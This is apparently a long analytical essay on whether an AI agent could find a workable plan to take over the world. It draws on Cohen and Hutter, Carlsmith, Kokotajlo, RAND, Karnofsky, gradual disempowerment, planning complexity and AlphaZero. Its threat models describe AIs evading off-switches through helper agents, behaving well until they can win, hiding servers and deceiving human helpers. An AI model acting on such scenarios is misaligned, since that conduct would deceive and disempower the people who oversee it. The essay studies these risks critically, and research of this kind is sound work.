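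In Assumption 5, this symmetry can lead to a contradiction. Consider two statements:

- The agent has a policy that ends in takeover whatever the defenders do.
- The defenders have a policy that prevents takeover whatever the agent does.

The two statements cannot both be true, because each side could then play its winning policy against the other's. Yet we have no theoretical argument against either. The defenders include governments, armies and technology companies, so their action space is at least as rich as the agent's. If Assumption 5 makes both statements probable, their probabilities add up to more than one, which is impossible for mutually exclusive statements.

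A supporter can avoid this problem by reading "possible" as "possible against the defence that people would actually put up". Both sides could then have a winning policy, with the defenders failing to use theirs. This reading is coherent, and the argument needs it. But whether a plan exists then depends on how well people would defend themselves, and we can hardly learn that from the absence of a theoretical argument.

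In their article for a general audience, which The Decoder also published, Cohen and Hutter assume that an agent could gain that much power rather than inferring it. This premise is clearer than Assumption 5 because a reader can see at once that it needs evidence.

### Naming the plan

Sceptics often ask for that evidence in the form of a plan that an AI could use to take over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long replied with an example from chess. An amateur who plays a world champion can be nearly certain of losing without knowing what moves the champion will make. Anyone who could always predict the champion's moves could play just as well. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same kind of argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

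We can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Nobody can name a workable plan for takeover, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because every workable plan might need more ingenuity than people have. It isn't evidence that a plan does exist either, since nobody could name one if there were none.

Our confidence in the champion comes from chess ratings, which summarise players' past results. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives about 0.91, and an 800-point lead about 0.99. These predictions work because they are based on a huge number of games with the same rules. There is no comparable rating for taking over the world, and we don't know how well skill at programming or persuasion would carry over to it.

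The champion also starts with a full set of pieces. Without a queen and both rooks, a champion would usually lose to a good club player. So the chess analogy assumes that the AI starts from a position it could win, which is the point Assumption 5 was supposed to settle.

It is therefore more reasonable to ask what the agent would have at the start, and what abilities could turn that into control, than to ask what specific steps it would take. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points to abilities that already give people power. The systems he worries about outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy. They also make plans using models of the world accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He asks whether the power-seeking of many systems could add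 up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and does not focus on a single system that dominates the world.

Carlsmith first estimated the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised this to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Both figures are for every step of his argument holding, including that somebody builds the systems and that they seek power, so his probability that large-scale power-seeking would succeed must be at least as high, and could be much higher.

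Carlsmith is careful about the most familiar evidence that intelligence leads to control, the fact that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. A single human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes from groups, technology and inherited knowledge as well as from individual brains. An AI would already have access to much of that knowledge, but so would the people it faced.

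Cohen's own sketch of a plan is brief and comes in a discussion of off-switches. He imagines an agent that gets a computer to run a program that creates a "helper agent". The helper then tries to secure power, and turning off the original agent no longer stops the plan. This is a sensible reason not to rely on an off-switch, but Cohen doesn't explain how the helper would secure power, which is the harder part of the plan.

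### Five hundred men and an empire

Small groups of people have taken over countries, although no AI has. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three such groups in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

| Conqueror | Force | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
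| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The larger Inca empire | Seized the emperor at their first meeting; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Largely carried out the plan by 1513, in Kokotajlo's account |

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of this. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder helped, but armoured men could still be killed, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill. The conquerors knew which promises they could break, and they turned local people against each other. They succeeded despite fighting among themselves. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

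Cortés won with a much larger force than he landed with. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up around one per cent of his army. He had found many people who already resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for AI. He imagines a war between human factions, not between humans and robots, in which the winning side has AI advisers who end up as the real rulers.

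A commenter objected that disease was mostly responsible for the conquistadors' success. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed a huge share of the native population, by some estimates 90 to 95 per cent, and had thrown the Inca empire into civil war before Pizarro arrived. The commenter added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three long history books, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall opinion hasn't changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without help from a plague or a civil war.

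The examples might also be unrepresentative. Kokotajlo replies that three such successes from one small region and period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquerors did not have many failures for every success. He also treats Afonso as a small test of his theory, because he predicted a third story of this kind before he had heard of Afonso, and then found it. But there were failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that came to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived to reach Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

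Attempts to dominate much more than one region have a worse record. Napoleon controlled most of western and central Europe in 1811 and had lost it by 1814. Germany and Japan conquered large territories in the Second World War, then lost to an alliance with far greater resources. Nobody has ever ruled the world, and even the British Empire, the largest in history, covered only about a quarter of its land. An AI could differ from these conquerors in important ways, since it would not grow old and could copy itself, but we can't assume that all the differences would be in its favour.

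Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had better judgement than their enemies because they had more experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades. Kokotajlo acknowledges that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might have the same benefits. That may be true, but the conquests aren't evidence for it, because on his account the conquerors had unusual experience but ordinary human intelligence.

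Afonso is probably the closest parallel. He wanted enough ports to control the trade between the empires around the Indian Ocean, and didn't try to rule the empires themselves. Takeover in Cohen's sense similarly requires control of strategically important infrastructure rather than of every town. But Afonso had ships and soldiers that could occupy a port, while an AI would need people or machines to do this for it.

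These cases support the claim that a group can sometimes gain control of a large state without starting with comparable resources. Because they actually happened, they provide a kind of evidence that Assumption 5 does not. However, controlling an empire is still far short of controlling the world.

### RAND's attempt to find a plan

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the question more directly in 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered three familiar dangers, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving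 aside whether it would try.

They first considered nuclear war, and concluded that it would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. An AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction. Other greenhouse gases are powerful enough to make the planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

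Vermeer lists four things the AI would need in any of these scenarios. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating once there were no people to support it. He and his colleagues concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. They also thought somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer thinks extinction would be "immensely challenging" to bring about but that the idea is not absurd. He doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

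Extinction is a fair test for Assumption 5, since no general theory rules it out. The RAND team looked for ways to cause it and found some they could not dismiss, each with demanding requirements. This falls far short of "probably possible". But Stanford's argument applies to their search. Three people considering three well-known dangers will miss things, and a responsible team that found a reliable method probably wouldn't publish it.

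A bigger limitation is that the study is about extinction, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. An AI that ruled over billions of living people would have taken over. An AI that released a deadly pathogen and stopped working when the power stations failed would have killed everyone without controlling anything. RAND's four requirements look different when the aim is control:

| Requirement | For extinction | For takeover |
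|---|---|---|
| Objective | To kill everyone | Any goal that control would serve |
| Physical systems | Those that could kill everyone | Enough infrastructure to prevent people from stopping the AI |
| Human help and secrecy | Until it is too late to respond | Until it is too late to respond, with human help perhaps needed for much longer |
| Operating without people | Essential | Unnecessary while enough people keep working for it |

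Takeover looks easier in the last row, since an AI could rely on human workers for as long as they obeyed it. It may or may not be easier in the second row. An AI that controlled a few dangerous facilities might be able to cause a disaster but not to govern anything, and a nuclear war would destroy much of the infrastructure it needed.

The Existential Risk Observatory's critique of the study, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI could take over first and cause extinction later. Once in control, it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have billions of years to finish. If so, the difficulties RAND raises about isolated communities matter much less. But this argument assumes that people have already lost control, so it doesn't help show that they would lose it.

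Vermeer also worked on a RAND exercise that deals more directly with takeover. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes its "robot insurgency" scenario, in which an AI controls robots, drones and infrastructure such as water and power supplies. The participants' priorities included analyzing AI and cyber threats quickly, making infrastructure more resilient and preparing a detailed response plan before any crisis. Because the scenario assumes that the AI controls these systems, the exercise is more useful for planning a response than for judging whether an AI could gain that control.

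### Hundreds of millions of workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems wouldn't need to be clever to take over if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside superintelligence and assumes that AI systems are about as capable as skilled remote workers.

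Training an AI model takes far more computing than running it. A company that had just trained the first such system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run many copies. Karnofsky uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A simplified calculation gives a similar number. If training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and one copy needs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

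Karnofsky notes that his figure is more than 100 times the size of the United States armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could add to their number by earning money to rent more computers and by researching how to run more copies on the same hardware. He asks the reader to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, similar in size to ours and growing rapidly, who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, even though they would have no bodies here.

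This argument relies much less on Assumption 5. People already earn money, hire people and do research, so we don't have to infer that these things are possible from the lack of a disproof. But Karnofsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate against humanity. If they didn't, we could infer little from their combined number about how much power any of them had. People could also turn off the computers that the AIs ran on. Karnofsky answers that a large population of AIs would probably "find some way" to protect itself, which is the same kind of inference as before, but about a smaller achievement.

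He does describe the smaller achievement in some detail. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies might own it for them, or the AIs might use a company's computers while appearing to do their normal work. They could also make a deal with a government. Once the AIs could do enough damage from their headquarters, people might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

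Karnofsky suggests that a huge AI population could fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground, though it would need a lot of electricity. AI chips of the mid-2020s perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so a copy that needs 10^14 operations a second would use about 100 watts. At that rate, 300 million copies would use 30 gigawatts, the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors. Better chips and more efficient software could reduce this greatly, and a smaller hidden group might be enough to start with. But a population large enough to rival ours would probably have to run mainly on computers that people had built for it and were willing to power.

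This fits Karnofsky's expectation that people will create huge numbers of AIs for profit and give them work throughout the economy, possibly including direct control of robots and weapons. The AIs could behave well until they had a good chance of winning, and only then act together. Most of their added power would come from customers and employers, so they would not need a scheme to obtain it.

### Control that people give away

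Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describing how people could lose power without any attack. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Someone whose work is necessary can refuse to do it, which gives them some influence even if they never vote or protest.

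If AI systems take over these functions, that influence shrinks. A company may replace its staff because its competitors have done so, and a government may use AI to make decisions because human officials are slower. Each of these choices can make sense to the person making it. The losses can reinforce one another, because people with less economic power find it harder to change the laws, and the laws then do less to protect their economic power. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to influence what happens to them, even though no AI planned it.

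This argument barely depends on assumption 5. The relevant evidence is about whether companies and governments are handing over decisions that would be hard to take back. A company that replaces its accountants with AI can hire accountants again as long as people still learn accounting, but an army that depends on AI to defend the country might find it much harder to switch back.

But the conclusion has changed too, because in gradual disempowerment there may be no single agent that has taken over. Many separate systems, together with the people who still benefit from them, could leave everyone else powerless. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that a single agent would find and carry out a plan to take over the world.

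The two ideas are connected because a gradual handover changes an agent's starting position. An agent with a rented server and an email account may have no workable plan today. A similar agent might have several if other AI systems came to run the power stations, ports and ministries it would have to capture. Whether a plan exists can therefore change from one decade to the next as people decide what to hand over, even though there is no good theoretical argument against takeover at any point.

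## Could a planner find it among so many possibilities?

Cohen thinks a sufficiently advanced agent will probably find a takeover plan if one exists. But a larger action space may also contain more useless plans to search through.

### A planner that overlooks nothing

Cohen's view is easiest to accept for AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed to act well in an unknown environment. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives more weight to shorter programs and drops those that contradict what it has seen. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest average reward, as predicted by the remaining programs. Cohen and colleagues consider an AIXI that has learned how people actually deliver its reward. They conclude that if some policy would let it take over the world and seize control of that reward, "AIXI would find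 that policy and execute it".

For AIXI, the answer is yes almost by definition. Hutter's formula takes a maximum over every possible policy, so AIXI considers them all, though it can misjudge them. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to find the maximum. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this.

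Hutter also described a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps, so choosing one action takes roughly t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. AIXI shows that a planner with unlimited computing would find a winning policy if its model evaluated that policy correctly, but a real planner needs shortcuts.

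### Searching 10^40 plans

If a plan has 20 steps and 100 options at each step, there are 100^20, or 10^40, possible plans. A computer that evaluated 10^18 of them every second would need 10^22 seconds, or about 3 × 10^14 years, to evaluate them all, which is more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. The fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s would be much slower than that, because they perform roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, and predicting how people would respond to a plan takes far more than one operation.

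Surprises make the problem harder. If the world can respond to each step in two ways, a planner that can take all the responses so far into account has to choose an action for about a million different situations. The number of such branching plans has more than two million digits. A planner can avoid listing them by working backwards from the last step, but events can still unfold in about 10^46 ways.

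The difficulty of finding a plan that works depends on the share of plans that work, not on the total number. If one plan in a million worked, a planner that tried plans at random would need about a million attempts on average, however many plans there were. Adding 100 useless options at each step would multiply the number of plans by about a million without adding any that work, lowering the share. A useful new option, such as access to a bank account, might make many plans work and so raise the share.

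### Dividing the task into stages

A planner needs far fewer evaluations if the task divides into independent stages. If the 20 steps form four such stages of five steps each, each stage has 100^5, or 10^10, possible sequences, and searching one stage at a time takes 4 × 10^10 evaluations. The same computer would finish in 40 billionths of a second, and a computer doing a million evaluations a second would take about 11 hours.

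But the planner has to recognise when it has completed a stage. In 1962, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon illustrated this with a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Somebody trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. Good locks don't click, and people who design encryption try to ensure that a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong key. An attacker then has to find another way in, such as stealing the key.

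The planner doesn't have to recognize the right sequence for each stage perfectly. Suppose it can only narrow the 10^10 possibilities for a stage to 1,000 that look promising. It has to continue from each of these, so the number of candidates grows a thousandfold with every stage. The whole search takes about 10^19 evaluations, or ten seconds on the fast computer. If the planner can only narrow each stage to a million candidates, the search takes about 10^28 evaluations, or about 300 years.

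Learned judgement can also cut the options at each step. A planner that kept only three of the 100 would have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, plans left. But it might discard an option it needs. If it keeps the right one 90 per cent of the time at each step, it has only about a 12 per cent chance of keeping the whole 20-step plan. This risk is probably greatest for plans unlike anything people have tried, since experience is a poor guide to which of their steps are promising.

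### Money, access and allies

The obvious steps toward takeover are getting money, access to computer systems and human allies. These help with most objectives, as Turner argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, so a planner can see that they are worth having before it knows exactly how it will use them.

Money works best as a stage in a plan, because the planner can check its bank balance and can usually spend the money in the same way wherever it came from. Access to a computer system is also fairly easy to confirm, because a login either works or fails, though defenders sometimes set up decoy systems to fool intruders. Allies are harder to assess, because people can lie about their loyalty.

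The figure of 4 × 10^10 was calculated as if these stages were independent, but they aren't. An agent that raises money by fraud may attract investigators who later cut off its access. The planner could add a condition to the first stage, such as earning the money legally, but it would have to know in advance which conditions matter.

A bigger problem is that money, access and allies may stop being good measures of progress. Many companies have billions of dollars, access to sensitive systems and loyal staff, yet none is close to unstoppable. An agent that kept acquiring more of all three might just end up like another rich company. Nobody has identified an intermediate result that a planner could use to check it was on the right route from powerful to unstoppable, so it may have to search this part without feedback, as with the safe that doesn't click.

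Still, an agent doesn't have to plan the last stage at the start. It could gather resources for years, then search again with more computing power and fewer steps left to plan. People do something similar when they save money without knowing what they will need it for. Planning in stages is much easier than planning all 20 steps in advance, provided the agent can reach a position from which some last stage would work.

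### What the complexity results show

Computer scientists have proved that planning is hard in general. In *classical planning*, the planner knows which of a list of facts are true and exactly what each action requires and changes. It has to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A fast method for every classical planning problem would therefore provide a fast method for everything else in PSPACE. Most experts think no such method exists, although nobody has proved this.

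Planning can be hard because even the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of discs between three pegs, 64 discs require 2^64 − 1 moves. At one move a second, this would take about 585 billion years.

Planning under uncertainty can be even harder. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that if a planner cannot observe everything and has no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always tell whether some plan would reach the goal with more than a given probability. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*.

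These proofs don't show that an AI couldn't find a takeover plan. They concern methods that must correctly solve every problem of a certain kind, including problems that would never come up in practice. The undecidability proof also allows plans of any length. A takeover plan would have to finish in a limited time, and a computer could in principle try every plan up to a fixed number of steps. In classical planning, considering only reasonably short plans makes the problem NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier but still hard in the worst case.

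As Bengio and colleagues noted, a good-enough plan will do. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory places no practical bounds on what AI can do, because the theory's results are mainly about how deterministic, fully general solutions behave as problems grow. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that the complexity objection relies on many questionable premises and leaves out extra resources, constant factors and the large gains that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. For example, one method may run 1,000 times faster than another in the same complexity class, and that difference could decide a contest.

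A planner can succeed without finding the best plan. Turner, citing Branwen, illustrates this with the deliberately absurd argument that Hitler could not conquer the world because he would have had to solve NP-hard problems efficiently to set up supply lines to North America. The argument fails because an army can win with supply lines that are far from optimal.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Branwen's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* replies that computational complexity is still a decent guide to how hard a problem is in practice, especially when the results concern approximate answers to average cases. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, goes further and calls computational hardness a sturdier foundation than "intelligence" for thinking about what AI can do.

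The commenter is right about which results would be most relevant, but it's hard to see how anyone could prove one about takeover. A mathematician can define an average case for a logic puzzle by generating puzzles at random, but nobody knows how to do the same for plans to take over the world.

Protein folding shows how misleading a worst-case result can be. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models, yet the AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Natural proteins are unlike the worst cases because they evolved to fold reliably. AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had already worked out, whereas an AI planning a takeover would have no comparable collection of successful takeovers to learn from.

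### Plans that only seem to work

A planner that searches quickly can still choose badly if its predictions are inaccurate. Suppose 1,000 takeover plans each have a true value of 0, and the planner estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 3.2 on average, even though its true value is 0. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

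Now add one plan that really works and has a true value of 3, which the planner estimates with the same kind of error.

| Worthless plans | Average estimate for the best-looking worthless plan | Chance that the working plan looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.5% |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 0.1% |

If a wider search only adds worthless plans, the planner becomes less likely to choose the good plan it has already found, because it may overrate a worthless one. A wider search might also find better plans, which would help. But the planner probably makes its largest errors when judging strange plans it has no experience of, so it is especially likely to overrate some of those.

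A planner that knows about the curse can lower its estimates to compensate. If it knew that nearly all takeover plans were worthless, it could dismiss an estimate of 3.2 as luck and do nothing. But to correct by the right amount, it has to know how large its errors are, which is hard for plans unlike anything it has tried.

Testing is a better remedy. If the planner measures its best-looking worthless plan again, with a new, independent error, the new estimate will be 0 on average. If it averages 100 independent measurements of every plan, its errors shrink to a tenth, and the best of 1,000 worthless plans looks worth only about 0.32. These measurements have to come from the world, because if the planner's world model omits the guard at the back door, simulating the plan 100 times will repeat the mistake.

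*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tiny error in a world model can reverse which of two nearly equal actions looks better. But a model can be badly wrong about irrelevant details and still rank every policy correctly. The paper proposes that an agent should follow its world model only when the predicted advantage is larger than a bound on the model's error, and otherwise gather more evidence.

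They tested the method on tasks in which language models had to use software tools. On one benchmark, the small model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 69 per cent of the time without a world model, 22.5 per cent when it always relied on one, and 78 per cent with the new method. Always relying on the world model helped Llama slightly on the other two benchmarks but made another small model, Qwen3-8B, worse on all three.

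This kind of checking can take many tests. Zhu and colleagues show that the number required grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so confirming an advantage one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many tests. Their simplest bound on the model's error also grows roughly with the square of the plan's length. Suppose each step can earn a reward of up to 1, and the model's predictions of the next state are off by at most 1 per cent. For a plan of 20 steps, the bound is 1.9 out of a possible total reward of 20. For 200 steps, it is 199 out of a possible 200, so it guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a planner needs repeated feedback to rely on long plans.

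An agent could test many parts of a takeover plan separately, such as whether a message persuades people or a program runs unnoticed. The final contest with people would be much harder to test, because they might switch the agent off after one failed attempt.

### What capable agents must know about the world

A theoretical result gives reason to expect capable agents to have fairly accurate world models. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment.

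In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of sub-goals, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the length of its longest series. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

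The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose we want to know the probability p that pressing a button opens a door. We give the agent a goal that involves pressing the button 100 times, and ask it to choose between two ways to succeed: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, and a competent agent will usually choose the more likely one. We repeat this with different values of k. If the agent changes its choice when k is about 30, p must be about 0.3. We learned this from the agent's choices alone, so its policy must contain the information.

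Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101 has an error of at most about 0.075 in its estimate of that probability. With a depth of 10,001, the maximum error falls to about 0.0075. So an agent that can achieve very long goals must know the probabilities quite precisely. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

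They also recovered world models from agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered models fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes has since extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. He also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals. But the goals in his proofs refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observed, and every state looked the same, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about how the environment worked.

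*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average, not on every goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that aren't told which of several environments they are in. If two environments look the same at some crucial point but call for different actions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them.

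These theorems give some support to the claim that a planner could find a takeover plan. Richens and colleagues point out that a world model learned from one set of tasks can help an agent achieve any well-defined objective, including ones it never trained for. An agent that learned to run businesses and manage computer networks would presumably learn a lot about getting money and access. But their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

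The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the same formula with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still not know whether the event ever happens. More generally, Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test. Ordinary work doesn't test an agent's knowledge of how governments and armies would respond to an attempted takeover.

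The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every failure, but people might permanently shut down an agent that tried to take over and failed. The goals that reveal a probability involve repeating the same action many times, but an agent might get only one chance at takeover.

Lu, Wu and colleagues argue in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that we should expect a general agent to understand some parts of its environment much better than others. They developed a way to check which of an agent's predictions are accurate, and tried it in a simulated maze with 625 cells. The agent planned its routes using a model it had built from limited experience. When they put a key and a door where the model had passed the check, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper where the model had failed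 the check, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

Their check requires reliable information about how the environment behaves, which might come from a simulator or from records of past interactions. An agent could find plenty of records about earning money or logging into computers, but nobody has records of the last stage of a takeover, and nobody knows how to build a trustworthy simulator of it.

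## What have game-playing and optimising programs found?

Board games, unlike takeovers, can be simulated accurately, because their rules determine exactly what each move does. Search has had its clearest successes in closed settings like these. Programs have found winning plans in games, and solutions to engineering problems, that no expert had considered. Most of these results date from before 2025, and some are more than twenty years old. Their relevance to takeover depends on how many attempts the program had and how serious the consequences of a failed attempt were.

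### How AlphaZero combines judgement and search

In 2017, the best chess programs examined as many positions as they could and scored them with formulas that experts had refined over decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that replaced the formulas with a neural network. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the final result, where a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

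These outputs guide a tree search. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulated continuations before each move. At every position in a simulation, it favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions so far and that it has not tried often. It then picks its move at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the search chose it.

The network learns from the finished games. If z is the actual result, p the network's move probabilities and π the probabilities that came out of the search, training reduces

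(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first term improves the network's predictions of who will win. The second makes its immediate choice of move more like the choice it would make after searching. The next search then starts from better judgement and produces better moves to learn from.

AlphaZero started with random play and learned chess from 44 million games against itself. It overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match between the two, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The same method beat the leading program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by 90 games to 8 with two draws. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

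AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. So learned judgement can discard nearly all the options without losing the good ones, which is the main thing a takeover planner would need. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero could tolerate errors in its estimates because its search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. A traditional chess search instead carries the largest error back to the move it is considering. Averaging partly remedies the optimiser's curse, but it can't remove a mistake that the network makes in every position of a certain kind.

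Some of what these programs found was new to people. In 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier program that had also studied human games, played a famous move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the recollections of David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators. Go players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some people watching thought the operator had made a mistake. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then abandoned some for its own, which top players now study. In chess, AlphaZero independently found all twelve of the most popular human openings, so its superhuman play looked fairly familiar.

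AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It could lose any number of them without harm, and its designers had given it the exact rules.

### Can longer thinking replace practice?

An agent can't practise taking over the world, but perhaps it could make up for this by thinking longer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured a similar trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and varied how much computing each used in training and in searching for a move.

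On the largest Hex board tested, a program with a tenth as much training as another could match its strength by searching about 15 times as much. But the search used the exact rules of Hex, and longer search can't correct a faulty world model.

Jones also found that playing strength grew smoothly with computing power, with no sudden jump that might indicate a key insight. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time. He points out that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. If Hex works like this, the stronger program wins because it has sampled more strategies, though Jones accepts that the matching odds could be a coincidence.

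The computing needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that trend continued, perfect play on a 19 × 19 board would need about 280 million times as much computing as on a 9 × 9 board. So a program can improve predictably and still be far from solving the largest problems.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found much the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. It estimated that, if the same law holds for larger games, AlphaZero's networks might have been up to 100 times too small for the computing power DeepMind used to train them. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that developers can use such laws to choose a level of play and work out in advance how much training that will take. Nobody can do this for takeover, because there is no series of small takeovers to extrapolate from.

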